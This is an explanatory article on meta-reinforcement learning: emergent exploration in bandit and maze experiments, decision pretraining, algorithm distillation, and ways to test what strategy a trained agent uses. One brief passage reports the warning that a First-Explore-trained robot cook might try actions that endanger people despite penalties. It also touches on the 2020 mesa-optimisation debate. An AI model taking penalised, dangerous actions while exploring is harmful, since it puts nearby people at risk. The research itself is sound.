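# Strategies that emerge from meta-reinforcement learning without being explicitly trained, and how to detect them

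## What meta-reinforcement learning is and what counts as an untrained strategy

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. It builds on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more frequent. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities for its next action. An episode is one run of interaction from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less.

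An agent trained to find the reward in one maze learns that maze. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring new ones. The designers may have rewarded only reaching the goal. They did not write the search strategy and often cannot say what it is. An emergent strategy is a behaviour, representation or computation that training produces even though no reward or term of the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) specifies it.

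### The two loops

Meta-RL has two learning processes. A slow outer loop changes the agent's weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network, across many tasks. A fast inner loop adapts the agent within a single task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Kitchens have different layouts, and pots and spices are hidden in cupboards and drawers, so the robot has to search for them and remember where they are. Training it from scratch in each home would be slow and possibly dangerous. An outer loop that runs over many training kitchens can produce a robot that finds its way around a new one with little experience. However, this requires far more training data, and the learned procedure may do badly in kitchens unlike those in the training set.

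In some meta-RL methods, the inner loop changes the weights too. For instance, the outer loop may find starting weights that need only a few further updates for each task. In memory-based methods, the weights stay fixed during a task and only the agent's memory changes. That memory may be the activity of a recurrent network, which carries over from one step to the next, or the record of past steps that a transformer reads each time it acts. In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes from this record, with no change in the weights. A meta-trained agent is one whose weights come from training over a distribution of tasks, so that it adapts within each.

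Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, set the problem out formally. Let $D$ be the task distribution: the collection of tasks together with their probabilities. At the start of each episode the training process draws a task $m$ from $D$ and wipes the agent's memory. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (x_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, x_t)$, which contains everything it has observed, done and received so far in this task, and it draws its action from a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$ with weights $\theta$. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the return averaged over tasks:

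$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim D}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi_\theta, m\right]\right]$$

This formula has no term for exploring, remembering or inferring. The task $m$ appears in the average, but the policy never receives $m$ as an input, so the agent can use only the history to choose its actions.

Beck and colleagues give a more general version, in which the agent meets the same task for several episodes in a row and only the returns from episode $K$ onwards count. With $K = 0$, every reward counts. With a larger $K$, poor results in the first $K$ episodes don't count against the agent, which changes how it learns to explore.

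### A two-armed bandit

The simplest task that needs an inner loop is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent has a limited number of pulls on several arms, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the agent does not observe. In the independent two-armed version of Wang and colleagues, each pull pays 1 or 0. Each episode lasts 100 pulls and has its own pair of probabilities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent was a recurrent network with 48 memory units. Its inputs were its last action, the reward that followed and the number of the current pull. After training the network for 20,000 episodes, the experimenters froze its weights and ran 300 new episodes.

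They scored agents by regret, which is the payout probability of the better arm minus that of the arm the agent chose, summed over every pull in the episode. The better of two uniformly drawn arms pays two thirds of the time on average, and a random choice pays half the time, so random play accumulates a regret of about 16.7 over 100 pulls.

The comparison covered three standard algorithms:

- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
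- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds to each arm's average payout a bonus that is larger for arms with fewer pulls, and takes the arm with the highest total.
- The Gittins index prices each arm at the most that a rational player would pay per pull to keep playing it, with the right to stop, and takes the arm with the highest price.

The trained network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher than the Gittins strategy. When the experimenters withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance. The network's score is an average over the five best of 100 randomly chosen training settings. The experimenters picked those five on one half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half, so luck in the selection does not inflate the result. The score still reflects what the training setup can produce with its best settings, and a typical run may do worse.

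The Gittins strategy is optimal in general only when the value of later rewards shrinks by a constant factor per step, as Lattimore (2015) points out in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*. Wang and colleagues were therefore slightly wrong to describe it as optimal for a fixed number of pulls. When those pulls are weighted equally, the strategy is a close approximation to the optimum, so the network fell short of a very good strategy, and the best possible performance is slightly higher than that strategy's.

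### Belief states and the Bayes-optimal policy

To say what the ceiling is, one has to say what a perfect player would carry in memory. Beck and colleagues treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the environment's state. The belief state is the set of probabilities of the possible hidden facts, given the history. On the bandit the hidden facts are the two payout probabilities, and because these start out uniform the belief takes a simple form. After $s$ wins and $f$ losses on an arm, the probability that its next pull wins is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, the formula that Ortega and colleagues work through for tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Four rows of an episode show it at work:

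| Latest pull | Left arm (wins, losses) | Right arm (wins, losses) | Chance that left pays next | Chance that right pays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| left wins | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| left loses | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| right wins | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If left had lost first and won second, the third row would be the same. The order of results carries no information about the arms, so the four counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything in the history that matters for the best decision. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal player as a small machine with two parts, one that updates the counts after each pull and one that turns the counts into an action. Storing only the counts saves a lot of memory, because ten pulls can unfold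 in 4¹⁰ ways, more than a million, but lead to only 286 different sets of counts.

In the third row, both arms have a 1/2 chance of a win on the next pull, but right is the better choice if two pulls remain. If the agent pulls left and wins, left's chance rises to 3/5 and the agent stays. If it loses, it moves to right, at 1/2. The expected return is 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.05. If the agent instead pulls right and wins, right's chance rises to 2/3, a larger increase because there was less evidence about that arm. If it loses, it can still move to left, at 1/2. The expected return is about 1.083. Carrying this calculation back from the last pull to the first gives the Bayes-optimal policy, the policy with the highest expected return when tasks come from the stated distribution.

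The Bayes-optimal policy performs best on average across tasks, but on any one task, a policy that already knew the details of that task would beat it. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver on a track of unknown slipperiness. Early on, the Bayes-optimal driver has to find out how the car grips, so it typically does worse than one that has the right settings from the start.

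Ortega and colleagues explain why training on reward should lead towards the Bayes-optimal policy. In training episodes where the left arm has won on its only pull, an agent that pulls it again wins two thirds of the time. This frequency matches the posterior probability of a win, without anyone having to compute it, because the training process drew the tasks from $D$ and hid them from the agent. A network that maximises average return must respond to these frequencies as the Bayes-optimal policy would. The argument assumes that training finds the maximum and that the network's memory can hold the sufficient statistic, and neither is guaranteed in practice.

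### Outer loops that imitate

The outer loop can also produce agents of this kind with ordinary supervised learning instead of reward. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called decision pretraining. The designers draw a task, collect a dataset $B$ of interactions with it (these can be random), pick a state $s$, and label it with the action $a^*$ that is optimal in that task. They can compute $a^*$ because they built the task. A transformer $M_\theta$ then learns to predict $a^*$ from $s$ and $B$, with the loss $-\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, B)$ summed over datasets of growing length. At test time the dataset starts empty. The model samples an action from its predicted probabilities, the result is added to the dataset, and the cycle repeats with fixed weights.

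The training labels are all optimal actions rather than exploratory ones. Lee and colleagues note that the model was "not explicitly trained to explore", yet its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling on five-armed bandits with noisy payouts. This exploration results from the loss. If arm 3 is the best arm in 40 percent of the tasks that fit the data so far, the loss is lowest when the model gives arm 3 a probability of 0.4. Drawing an action from these probabilities is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for a model that fits its training distribution perfectly, provided that whoever collected the data had no inside information about the task. For tasks with many states, the proof requires a modified training procedure, which their practical version only approximates.

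*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the result as forming a posterior over tasks, sampling one task from it, and following the optimal policy for that task. This description summarizes the model's choices and is not evidence that the network carries out these three steps internally.

The model can also do better than the algorithm that supplied its data. In another experiment, the payouts depended linearly on hidden features of the arms, and the pretraining data came from a Thompson sampler that did not use this linear structure. The pretrained model clearly outperformed that sampler and did nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the features in advance.

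Algorithm distillation, introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), uses another learner's actions as training labels. The designers run a conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and record everything it does, from its early, poor episodes to its later, good ones. A transformer then learns to predict each next action from a stretch of this record spanning several episodes. Because the source algorithm improves along the way, the model must output a somewhat better policy than the one in its context to predict accurately. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) continues work on the method.

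In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) describe algorithm distillation and decision pretraining as methods by which a model learns to imitate the average of what an expert would do, given the history. In algorithm distillation, the expert sees only the history, so the model can copy it directly. In decision pretraining, the expert sees the task itself, which the model cannot, and averaging over the possible tasks produces the model's exploration.

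Whether a strategy counts as untrained therefore depends on the outer loop. A distilled model that explores is reproducing actions from its training targets, so its exploration is much weaker evidence of an emergent strategy than the same behaviour after decision pretraining or training on reward. The training signals also favour different kinds of exploration. Ortega and colleagues show that training on expert actions yields a Thompson sampler, while training on reward yields a Bayes-optimal agent. In the third row of the table above, each arm is equally likely to be the better one, so an ideal decision-pretrained agent would choose between them at random, while an ideal reward-trained agent with two pulls left would always take the right arm.

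Researchers study these agents together because they pose the same problem after training. Their weights are fixed, but their behaviour improves as the history grows. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that the network seems to run some known or unknown learning algorithm each time it processes its context. Such agents can also arise unintentionally. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that any collection of sequences in which earlier observations help with later decisions will train some form of in-context learning, even if only the ability to store a new pattern and repeat it after a delay. Ortega and colleagues show that even a single long stream of data can have this effect, because an agent with finite memory must return to some memory state repeatedly, and each return in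 effect starts a new task. They list this spontaneous meta-learning as an open problem in AI safety because designers cannot easily control what the agent learns by it.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Researchers use "emergent" to describe behaviour, internal structure and shortcuts, but evidence for one of these can be useless as evidence for another.

Exploration is the standard example of emergent behaviour. It raises the return but is not rewarded directly, since the bandit task rewards wins and gives no bonus for trying the less familiar arm. To check that exploration was not trained explicitly, one has to read the whole loss as well as the reward. Wang and colleagues included a term that favours random actions, a common way to keep training from settling too early, and reduced its weight to zero over the course of training. That term favours randomness whatever the history, so it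 cannot explain an agent that samples an arm because it has little evidence about it. Behavioural tests must then show that the agent's choices depend on its history in the way exploration requires, and that this dependence disappears when the relevant information is missing, as it did when the network lost its reward input.

Good behaviour is not enough to establish claims about what a network represents internally, such as win and loss counts on the bandit or a rough map in an agent that navigates. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared two kinds of agent on a two-armed bandit. One was trained on reward alone, and the other was also trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards. Both reached the optimal policy, but the internal states of the agent trained on reward alone matched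 the true belief states less well. A belief-like summary is less surprising, and less clearly "untrained", in a network that was trained to predict. Ortega and colleagues had already noted that training does not force the memory into its most compact form, and that two runs from different starting weights can end with differently organised memories. To support a claim about internal structure, researchers have to read the network's activity, then alter it and check whether the agent's actions change as they would if the claim were true.

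A shortcut is a rule that works on the training tasks but fails elsewhere. Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that early meta-trained agents relied on one, in which the network identifies the training task most like the current one and then acts as if it were that task. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), also a survey, reports the broader finding that sequence models can shift between memorising, identifying a familiar system and learning something new in context, depending on their training data.

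Wang and colleagues also trained agents on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always add up to one. A loss on the left arm is then exactly as informative as a win on the right, so an agent can play optimally on every training task by keeping a single running tally of evidence for left against right. If the same agent faced two independent arms that pay 20 and 10 percent of the time, nearly every loss on one arm would send it back to the other, and it would never settle on the better one. Only tasks from outside the training distribution can expose such a shortcut, and only if the shortcut and the fuller strategy lead to different actions on them. Wang and colleagues found that training on linked arms did hurt performance on independent ones. The tally would produce such a drop, but so would other rules that rely on the link between the arms.

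## Work out which strategies the training setup pays for

The training tasks alone were enough to predict that agents trained on linked arms would do badly on independent ones, since agents that ignored the link would have earned less reward in training. In other setups too, a researcher can list what varies between the training tasks before examining an agent, find out which observations reveal it, and calculate whether the information adds more reward than the agent loses by gathering it. The researcher can then predict how the agent will behave if training succeeds.

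### Why return favours acting on a belief state

The prediction rests on the argument by Ortega and colleagues that frequencies in the training episodes match posterior probabilities. Among the episodes that reach any history $h$, the share in which the hidden task is $m$ equals $P(m \mid h)$. The best average return available after taking action $a$ is then

$$Q^*(h,a) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \max_{a'} Q^*(h', a') \;\middle|\; m, h, a \right]$$

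where $r$ is the next reward and $h'$ is the history extended by the action and its result. The hidden task affects this value only through $P(m \mid h)$. If two histories leave the agent in the same position, with the same probabilities over tasks and the same number of steps to go, they have the same best actions. A policy that maximises return must therefore act as if it updated a belief state, whether or not anything in the network resembles a list of probabilities.

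Exploration comes from the second term in the brackets, the best return after $h'$. Some actions have results that help the agent tell the likely tasks apart and choose better afterwards. Such an action can have the highest value even if its immediate reward is the lowest available.

All this describes the policy with the highest return, which a trained network may not learn. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the optimum. The network needs enough capacity, and the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with episode length unless regularities in the tasks let different histories share a memory state. The outer loop must also converge, which is harder for an agent than for a system that only predicts, because the agent's current policy determines the data it trains on. Ortega and colleagues suggest starting with random actions and slowly reducing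 the randomness, on a schedule that designers usually find by trial and error. Even if training succeeds, the return doesn't constrain what the agent does after histories that never occurred in training.

There is no general method for predicting which strategies a training setup rewards. Ortega and colleagues ask what property a class of tasks must have for the agent to acquire a given capability, but they knew of no formal language adequate for answering. In practice, researchers work out the prediction separately for each setup.

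### An arm that pays in information

Wang and colleagues built a bandit for which the calculation can be done by hand. It has ten ordinary arms. One of them, the target, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The target changes at random from episode to episode. An eleventh, informative arm gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. Rewards have no noise, and an episode lasts five pulls. The informative arm gives 0.55 on average, while an ordinary arm chosen at random gives 1.4.

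An agent that starts with the informative arm knows the target for the other four pulls, so it earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. An agent could instead try the ordinary arms one by one and stay with the target once it finds it. It has found the target by pull $t$ with probability $t/10$, so its average reward on that pull is $1 + 0.4t$. Over five pulls it earns an average of 1.4 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.6 + 3.0 = 11. An agent that tries one ordinary arm first, then turns to the informative arm if that arm isn't the target, earns about 17.4 on average.

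| Pulls in the episode | Informative arm first | Search of the ordinary arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11 |

If the agent gets only one pull, the information is useless because the episode ends before the agent can act on it. With two pulls, the agent already does better by pulling the informative arm first.

The best strategy also depends on how training counts rewards. Wang and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, which lowers the five-pull totals to about 12.4 for using the informative arm first and 6.8 for searching. If the factor were 0.2, searching would be slightly better. Objectives that leave the first episodes unscored, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes, favour gathering information even more. If the first of two pulls were unscored, using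 it on the informative arm would lead to a reward of 5 on the second, compared with an average of 1.8 after trying an ordinary arm.

The prediction changes again if the outer loop trains the agent by imitation. In decision pretraining, the label in this example is always the target, never the informative arm, so an ideal agent would never pull the informative arm. It would search the ordinary arms, as Thompson sampling does, and earn 11.

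Wang and colleagues trained an agent on reward, and it behaved as the calculation predicts. It pulled the informative arm first and the target arm every time after that. Thompson sampling searched the ordinary arms, even when given the true probabilities. UCB did worse still, because it tries every arm once even after finding the target.

This is better evidence of exploration than low regret on an ordinary bandit, because the informative arm here has the lowest expected payout. On an ordinary bandit, an arm worth learning about may also have the highest expected payout. The first pull alone could still be a fixed habit, since it is the same in every episode. The second pull shows adaptation because it depends on what the first one revealed.

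Two features of the setup made the strategy easier to learn. The informative arm was always number eleven, so the outer loop could store its position in the weights, and the agent had to infer only the target's position from the history. The agent also received its last reward as a one-hot code, with a separate input for each possible value, so it didn't have to tell 0.2 from 0.3 on a continuous scale.

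### When finding out costs too much

Sometimes the calculation predicts that an agent will not adapt at all. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a two-armed bandit with a safe arm that always pays 0 and a risky arm. For each episode they drew the risky arm's average payout $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each pull then added noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The risky arm is usually the worse choice, but a larger $\sigma_p$ makes it the better one more often. Suppose an agent spends $n$ of its $T$ pulls testing the risky arm and then keeps to whichever arm looks better. Its average return is

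$$-n + (T-n)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mu \cdot P(\hat{\mu} > 0 \mid \mu)\,\right]$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after the test.

Without noise, one pull reveals $\mu$, so the break-even point is easy to find. With $\sigma_p = 1$, knowing $\mu$ adds about 0.083 to the expected reward of each remaining pull, while the test itself loses 1 on average, so testing increases expected total reward only in episodes of at least 14 pulls. With $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the episode must last at least 237 pulls. Noise makes testing less worthwhile because a single result is then less reliable.

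Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on a grid of values for the two standard deviations and counted how often each network pulled the risky arm when that arm's average payout was −1. The networks explored where the formula predicts that exploration is worthwhile. Elsewhere they always took the safe arm, even in episodes where the risky arm was better. Longer episodes shifted the boundary between these two behaviours in the predicted direction. The formula slightly underestimates the value of exploration because it assumes the length of the test is fixed in advance, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent could stop early after bad results.

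Close to the boundary, the two strategies get almost the same return, and the prediction becomes less reliable. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights, using settings just inside the region where exploration is optimal. Some networks never tried the risky arm, while others explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. A prediction should therefore include the difference in return between the best strategy and the second-best. If the difference is small, a second training run may produce an agent with a different strategy.

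The same authors found a similar effect of episode length in a small grid world. A low reward was always in the same place, a medium one had 5 possible locations and a high one had 11. Agents trained on short episodes walked straight to the low reward every time. With longer training episodes they first searched for the medium reward, and with the longest they searched for the high one. Agents earned less reward per step when tested on episodes much longer or shorter than those in training. To predict the strategy, a researcher therefore needs to know the number of steps in a training episode, among other things.

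### Removing the conditions one at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which training on reward alone should produce exploration. The task must repeat for long enough that early discoveries stay useful, the agent must remember those discoveries, and training must credit an early action with the later rewards it makes possible. The informative-arm bandit meets all three conditions. Rentschler and Roberts tested the conditions by ablation, removing each in turn and observing the effect.

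Their agent was a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. It then took the action with the highest estimate. One environment was a bandit with three arms, where an episode is a single pull. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid with a goal and several holes, where reaching the goal in $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$. Each task lasted for a random number of episodes, called a block, before a new task replaced it. They varied the average length of a block, the number of tokens (units of the record) that the agent could see, and a discount factor applied between episodes. When this factor is zero, training ignores rewards in later episodes. They rescaled rewards so that random play scores 0 and an agent that knows the task scores 1.

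| Setting | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Full setup: blocks of 30 episodes, 1,024 tokens, credit across episodes | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens | −0.052 | not tested |
| No credit across episodes | no appreciable drop | 0.408 |

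Performance fell to chance without repetition or without enough memory. Frozen Lake required more memory because its episodes are longer. Removing the third condition, credit across episodes, made little difference in the bandit but a substantial difference in Frozen Lake.

These scores are weaker evidence about exploration than they appear, because Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by total reward. When a bandit block lasts one pull, every pull is on a new set of arms and no strategy can do better than chance. Even Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.066 in this setting. A score near zero therefore shows that exploring was useless there, but it doesn't show whether the agent stopped exploring. The memory ablation has the same weakness, because an agent that can't remember its results will get little reward however much it explores.

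Records of where an agent goes are more direct evidence. *METTA* (2026) compares agents in a maze with rare rewards. Agents that made little use of earlier episodes repeated similar routes, while one with an added episodic memory searched widely at first and later headed more directly for the goal. Rentschler and Roberts also mapped their agent's visits on one Frozen Lake grid over ten trials. The agent never reached the goal in the first three episodes. It spent 85 percent of its steps in the early episodes on the starting square and the one next to it, though Rentschler and Roberts describe those episodes as wide exploration. Its visits spread outward from the start in later episodes, and by episodes 8 to 30 it was reaching the goal and almost never fell into holes. In some trials it never found the goal, and the worst failures came from walking into walls.

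Rentschler and Roberts propose that the bandit agent did well, even though training ignored later pulls, because of an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. With the discount factor at zero, the network learns to estimate the immediate reward of each arm. If its estimates were the exact averages, choosing the arm with the highest estimate would be pure exploitation. But transformers can produce outputs that vary almost at random with the details of a long context. If this variation is large when the agent has little evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates, each estimate acts like one of the random draws in Thompson sampling. They support this explanation by running the agent repeatedly on the same bandit with different random records in its context. Its choices varied a great deal at first and became more consistent over time.

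The test was complicated by the experimenters filling the context with the results of random actions beforehand. If some of these results came from the arms under test, they gave the agent information it would otherwise have had to explore to get. If they all came from other arms, they could still make the agent's first choices differ between trials, even if the agent wasn't responding to its own uncertainty.

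A simpler strategy, greedy play, could also explain the bandit result. Suppose payout probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1 and an agent always pulls the arm with the highest estimated average payout. After one loss, its estimate for that arm falls from 1/2 to 1/3, below the 1/2 for an untried arm, so it switches. An agent that seeks only immediate reward will therefore try several arms whenever its first results are poor. Rentschler and Roberts did not compare their agent with a greedy one, so the bandit result doesn't establish that their agent was sampling. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof for their account of the mechanism.

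Neither explanation accounts for an agent solving the informative-arm bandit. Thompson sampling never pulls the informative arm, because in every possible task some other arm gives a reward of 5. A greedy player avoids it because it has the lowest expected reward. Learning to give up reward now for information that helps only later requires credit assignment over time, and the drop from 0.670 to 0.408 in Frozen Lake is consistent with this.

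### Strategies that pay but that training fails to find

Even when all three conditions hold, the outer loop can miss the best strategy. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) trained agents on bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm's average reward was always 0.5. For each episode, they drew the other nine arms' average rewards from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they added noise to each pull. The best of those nine usually averages far more than 0.5, so a good strategy is to test them and then keep pulling the best one.

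On a bandit task, RL², the standard method of training a recurrent network on total reward, earned 56.1 on average, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3. In four of five training runs, the RL² agent pulled only the safe arm and earned exactly 50. When Norman and Clune lowered the safe arm's reward from 0.5 to 0, RL²'s return more than doubled, to 117.9.

Norman and Clune attribute this to the order in which the agent learns its skills. Early in training, the agent doesn't reliably return to a good arm after finding one, so its pulls on the uncertain arms give an average reward of about 0, while the safe arm gives 0.5. The outer loop then trains the agent to pull the uncertain arms less often. Once it stops pulling them, it has no results from which to learn how to exploit a good arm.

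The same failure appeared in a dark grid with eight hidden objects, each worth between −4 and 2. An object is worth −1 on average, and only a third of the objects are positive, with an average value of 1. Visiting an unknown object therefore raises the expected total only if the agent later returns to the good ones more than three times. RL² and two newer methods ended with totals close to zero, mostly because they learned to stay still. When the objects were worth between 0 and 2, so that exploring could not lose reward, RL² earned 7.2 over ten episodes. Longer training did not help. Two of the methods settled on staying still almost at once, and the third ended the same way after ten times as much training.

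The informative-arm bandit also requires a sacrifice, of 0.85 on the first pull, and the agent did learn to make it. This is likely because the agent needs little skill for the sacrifice to raise its total reward. An untrained agent that pulls ordinary arms at random gets a total reward of 7 in five pulls. Starting with the informative arm beats this if the agent then picks the target on just over 15 percent of its remaining pulls, and chance already gives 10 percent. In Norman and Clune's bandit, an agent that tries each uncertain arm once and then spreads its mistakes over those arms must return to the best-looking one on roughly half of the remaining pulls to beat the safe arm, while chance gives one in nine. A prediction from the training setup should include this break-even skill as well as the best strategy. If an untrained agent falls far below the break-even level, it may never learn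 the strategy.

The details of training may matter as well. Lange and Sprekeler, like Wang and colleagues, phased out a term favouring random actions during training, and found this important for their results. But poor settings probably don't explain why RL² failed on the bandit, because Norman and Clune searched for good settings separately for each version of the task.

Their method, First-Explore, removes the early penalty by training two policies. The exploit policy is trained to earn as much as possible in a single episode, given the results of earlier exploration. The explore policy gets credit only if the exploit episode after it beats the best result so far. After training, the method chooses how many exploration episodes to run before switching to the exploit policy. First-Explore earned 127.7 on the bandit and 2.0 on the dark grid. For language models that search for information,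 *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes a milder option in which designers set the reward of chosen exploration episodes to zero, so only the later episodes drive training.

Both methods change which strategies the training setup rewards, with predictable side effects. First-Explore's explore policy loses nothing by incurring penalties, so Norman and Clune warn that a robot cook trained this way might try actions that endanger people, even though the reward function penalizes those actions.

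### The 2020 dispute over emergent learning

These experiments help to settle part of a dispute from 2020. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist and co-author of Wang and colleagues' paper, said in an interview that a second learning algorithm had emerged spontaneously in the group's networks. He thought this was bound to happen in any system with memory that trains by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Adam Scholl brought the interview to the attention of AI safety researchers and took it as tentative evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses that term for cases where a learned model is itself an optimiser.

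Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory already predicted the result. In a bandit the agent cannot see which arm is best, so a good policy must depend on past observations, and reinforcement learning often finds near-optimal policies. We should therefore expect an agent to try several arms and settle on the best one. Shah was happy to call this a learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as news and to drawing conclusions from it about what happens inside the network. Many different computations produce the same good behaviour, so the behaviour is almost no evidence that the weights encode a search through possible actions.

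Scholl answered that the researchers had been surprised, although several had published on machine learning before. Scholl also pointed to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which the agent's choices looked like those of a planner, and found it hard to imagine how an agent could escape new mazes without searching in some sense. Shah replied that people meant different things by "search". If the word covers any system that learns quickly as it acts, every generally capable agent searches by definition, and no experiment could be evidence for or against that.

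Another participant suggested that a crude rule might be enough, such as choosing the option with the best recent rewards 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. A defender of the stronger reading replied that this rule is suboptimal and that the evidence suggested trained networks track the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal policy. That reply addresses how much the network remembers, but not whether it compares possible actions before choosing one.

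Botvinick's claim that the effect is unavoidable was too strong. Lange and Sprekeler's networks had memory and trained by reinforcement learning on related tasks, but many of them learned a fixed choice because adapting would have reduced their total reward. Norman and Clune's agents met the same conditions and failed to adapt even though adapting would have increased their reward. Shah was right that theory predicts the behaviour of a successfully trained agent, down to which arm it should pull first. But inferring the trained policy from the best one is less reliable than the bandit results suggested. Shah had noted that this inference came with many caveats, and the break-even skill is one of them.

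The theory does not predict whether an agent will search internally. An agent could solve the informative-arm bandit with a table of ten entries, one for each possible clue, or by comparing the expected return of all eleven arms before every pull, and both methods earn 20.55. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* addresses the question by examining a network directly. It reports finding plans in the internal activity of an agent trained without a built-in model of its environment. Altering these plans changed the agent's actions, and the procedure that formed them strongly resembled a search running forwards and backwards at the same time.

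## List the rival strategies that would earn nearly the same reward

An agent on the informative-arm bandit can earn a high return by looking up a stored clue or by comparing all the arms before every pull, so return alone can't show which it does. Many tasks also have rivals that act differently from the intended strategy, but so rarely or with so little lost reward that training hardly favors one over the other. Researchers should list the rivals before testing, because if they test only the intended strategy, good performance will seem to confirm it even when a rival would have done as well.

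### How a rival gets close to the best return

Let $V^*(h)$ be the highest of the values $Q^*(h,a)$ over all actions, which is the best average return still available after history $h$. A policy $\pi$ then falls short of the best possible return by

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \big(V^*(h_t) - Q^*(h_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

Each term is the return that the policy loses by its action at step $t$. The average is over the histories that the policy reaches in the training tasks, so rare mistakes add little to it. A mistake that loses one unit of reward but happens once in a thousand episodes adds 0.001, which the random variation between training runs will usually hide.

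One way to find rivals is to take away something that the intended strategy uses, such as memory, and work out the best return without it. On the informative-arm bandit, a policy that ignores its history earns 7 on average at best. A return near the optimum of 20.55 rules that policy out, but the stored table of clues stays on the list. For an agent that has to find a hidden goal in a maze, the list might look like this:

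| Strategy | What the agent does in the maze | Training setups that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the tasks | Recognises one of the training mazes and follows a stored route | Few tasks, long training, a large network |
| Surface statistics | Searches places that resemble past goal locations | Rules that leave strong statistical traces |
| Reacting to the present | Responds to what is in view, without memory | Observations that already reveal the hidden fact |
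| Fixed habit | Tries the same route first in every maze | Short episodes, or tasks with similar solutions |
| Inferring the rule | Works out from the history where the goal must be | Many varied tasks on which the other strategies lose reward |

The memoryless rival is easy to overlook when designers randomise a simulator's physics and expect the agent to infer it. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measures predictive headroom, which is how much knowing the hidden physics improves a prediction of the next state once the current state and action are known. In one of the paper's environments, a hidden wind pushes an agent around a small grid. If every wind were equally likely at each place the agent visited, the headroom would be 0.620 nats, a unit of information. But an agent near the north wall probably got there because the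 wind blows north, and accounting for such clues lowers the headroom to 0.077 nats. In a second environment, where one of four hidden corners attracts a moving object, the same correction lowers it from 1.006 to 0.109 nats.

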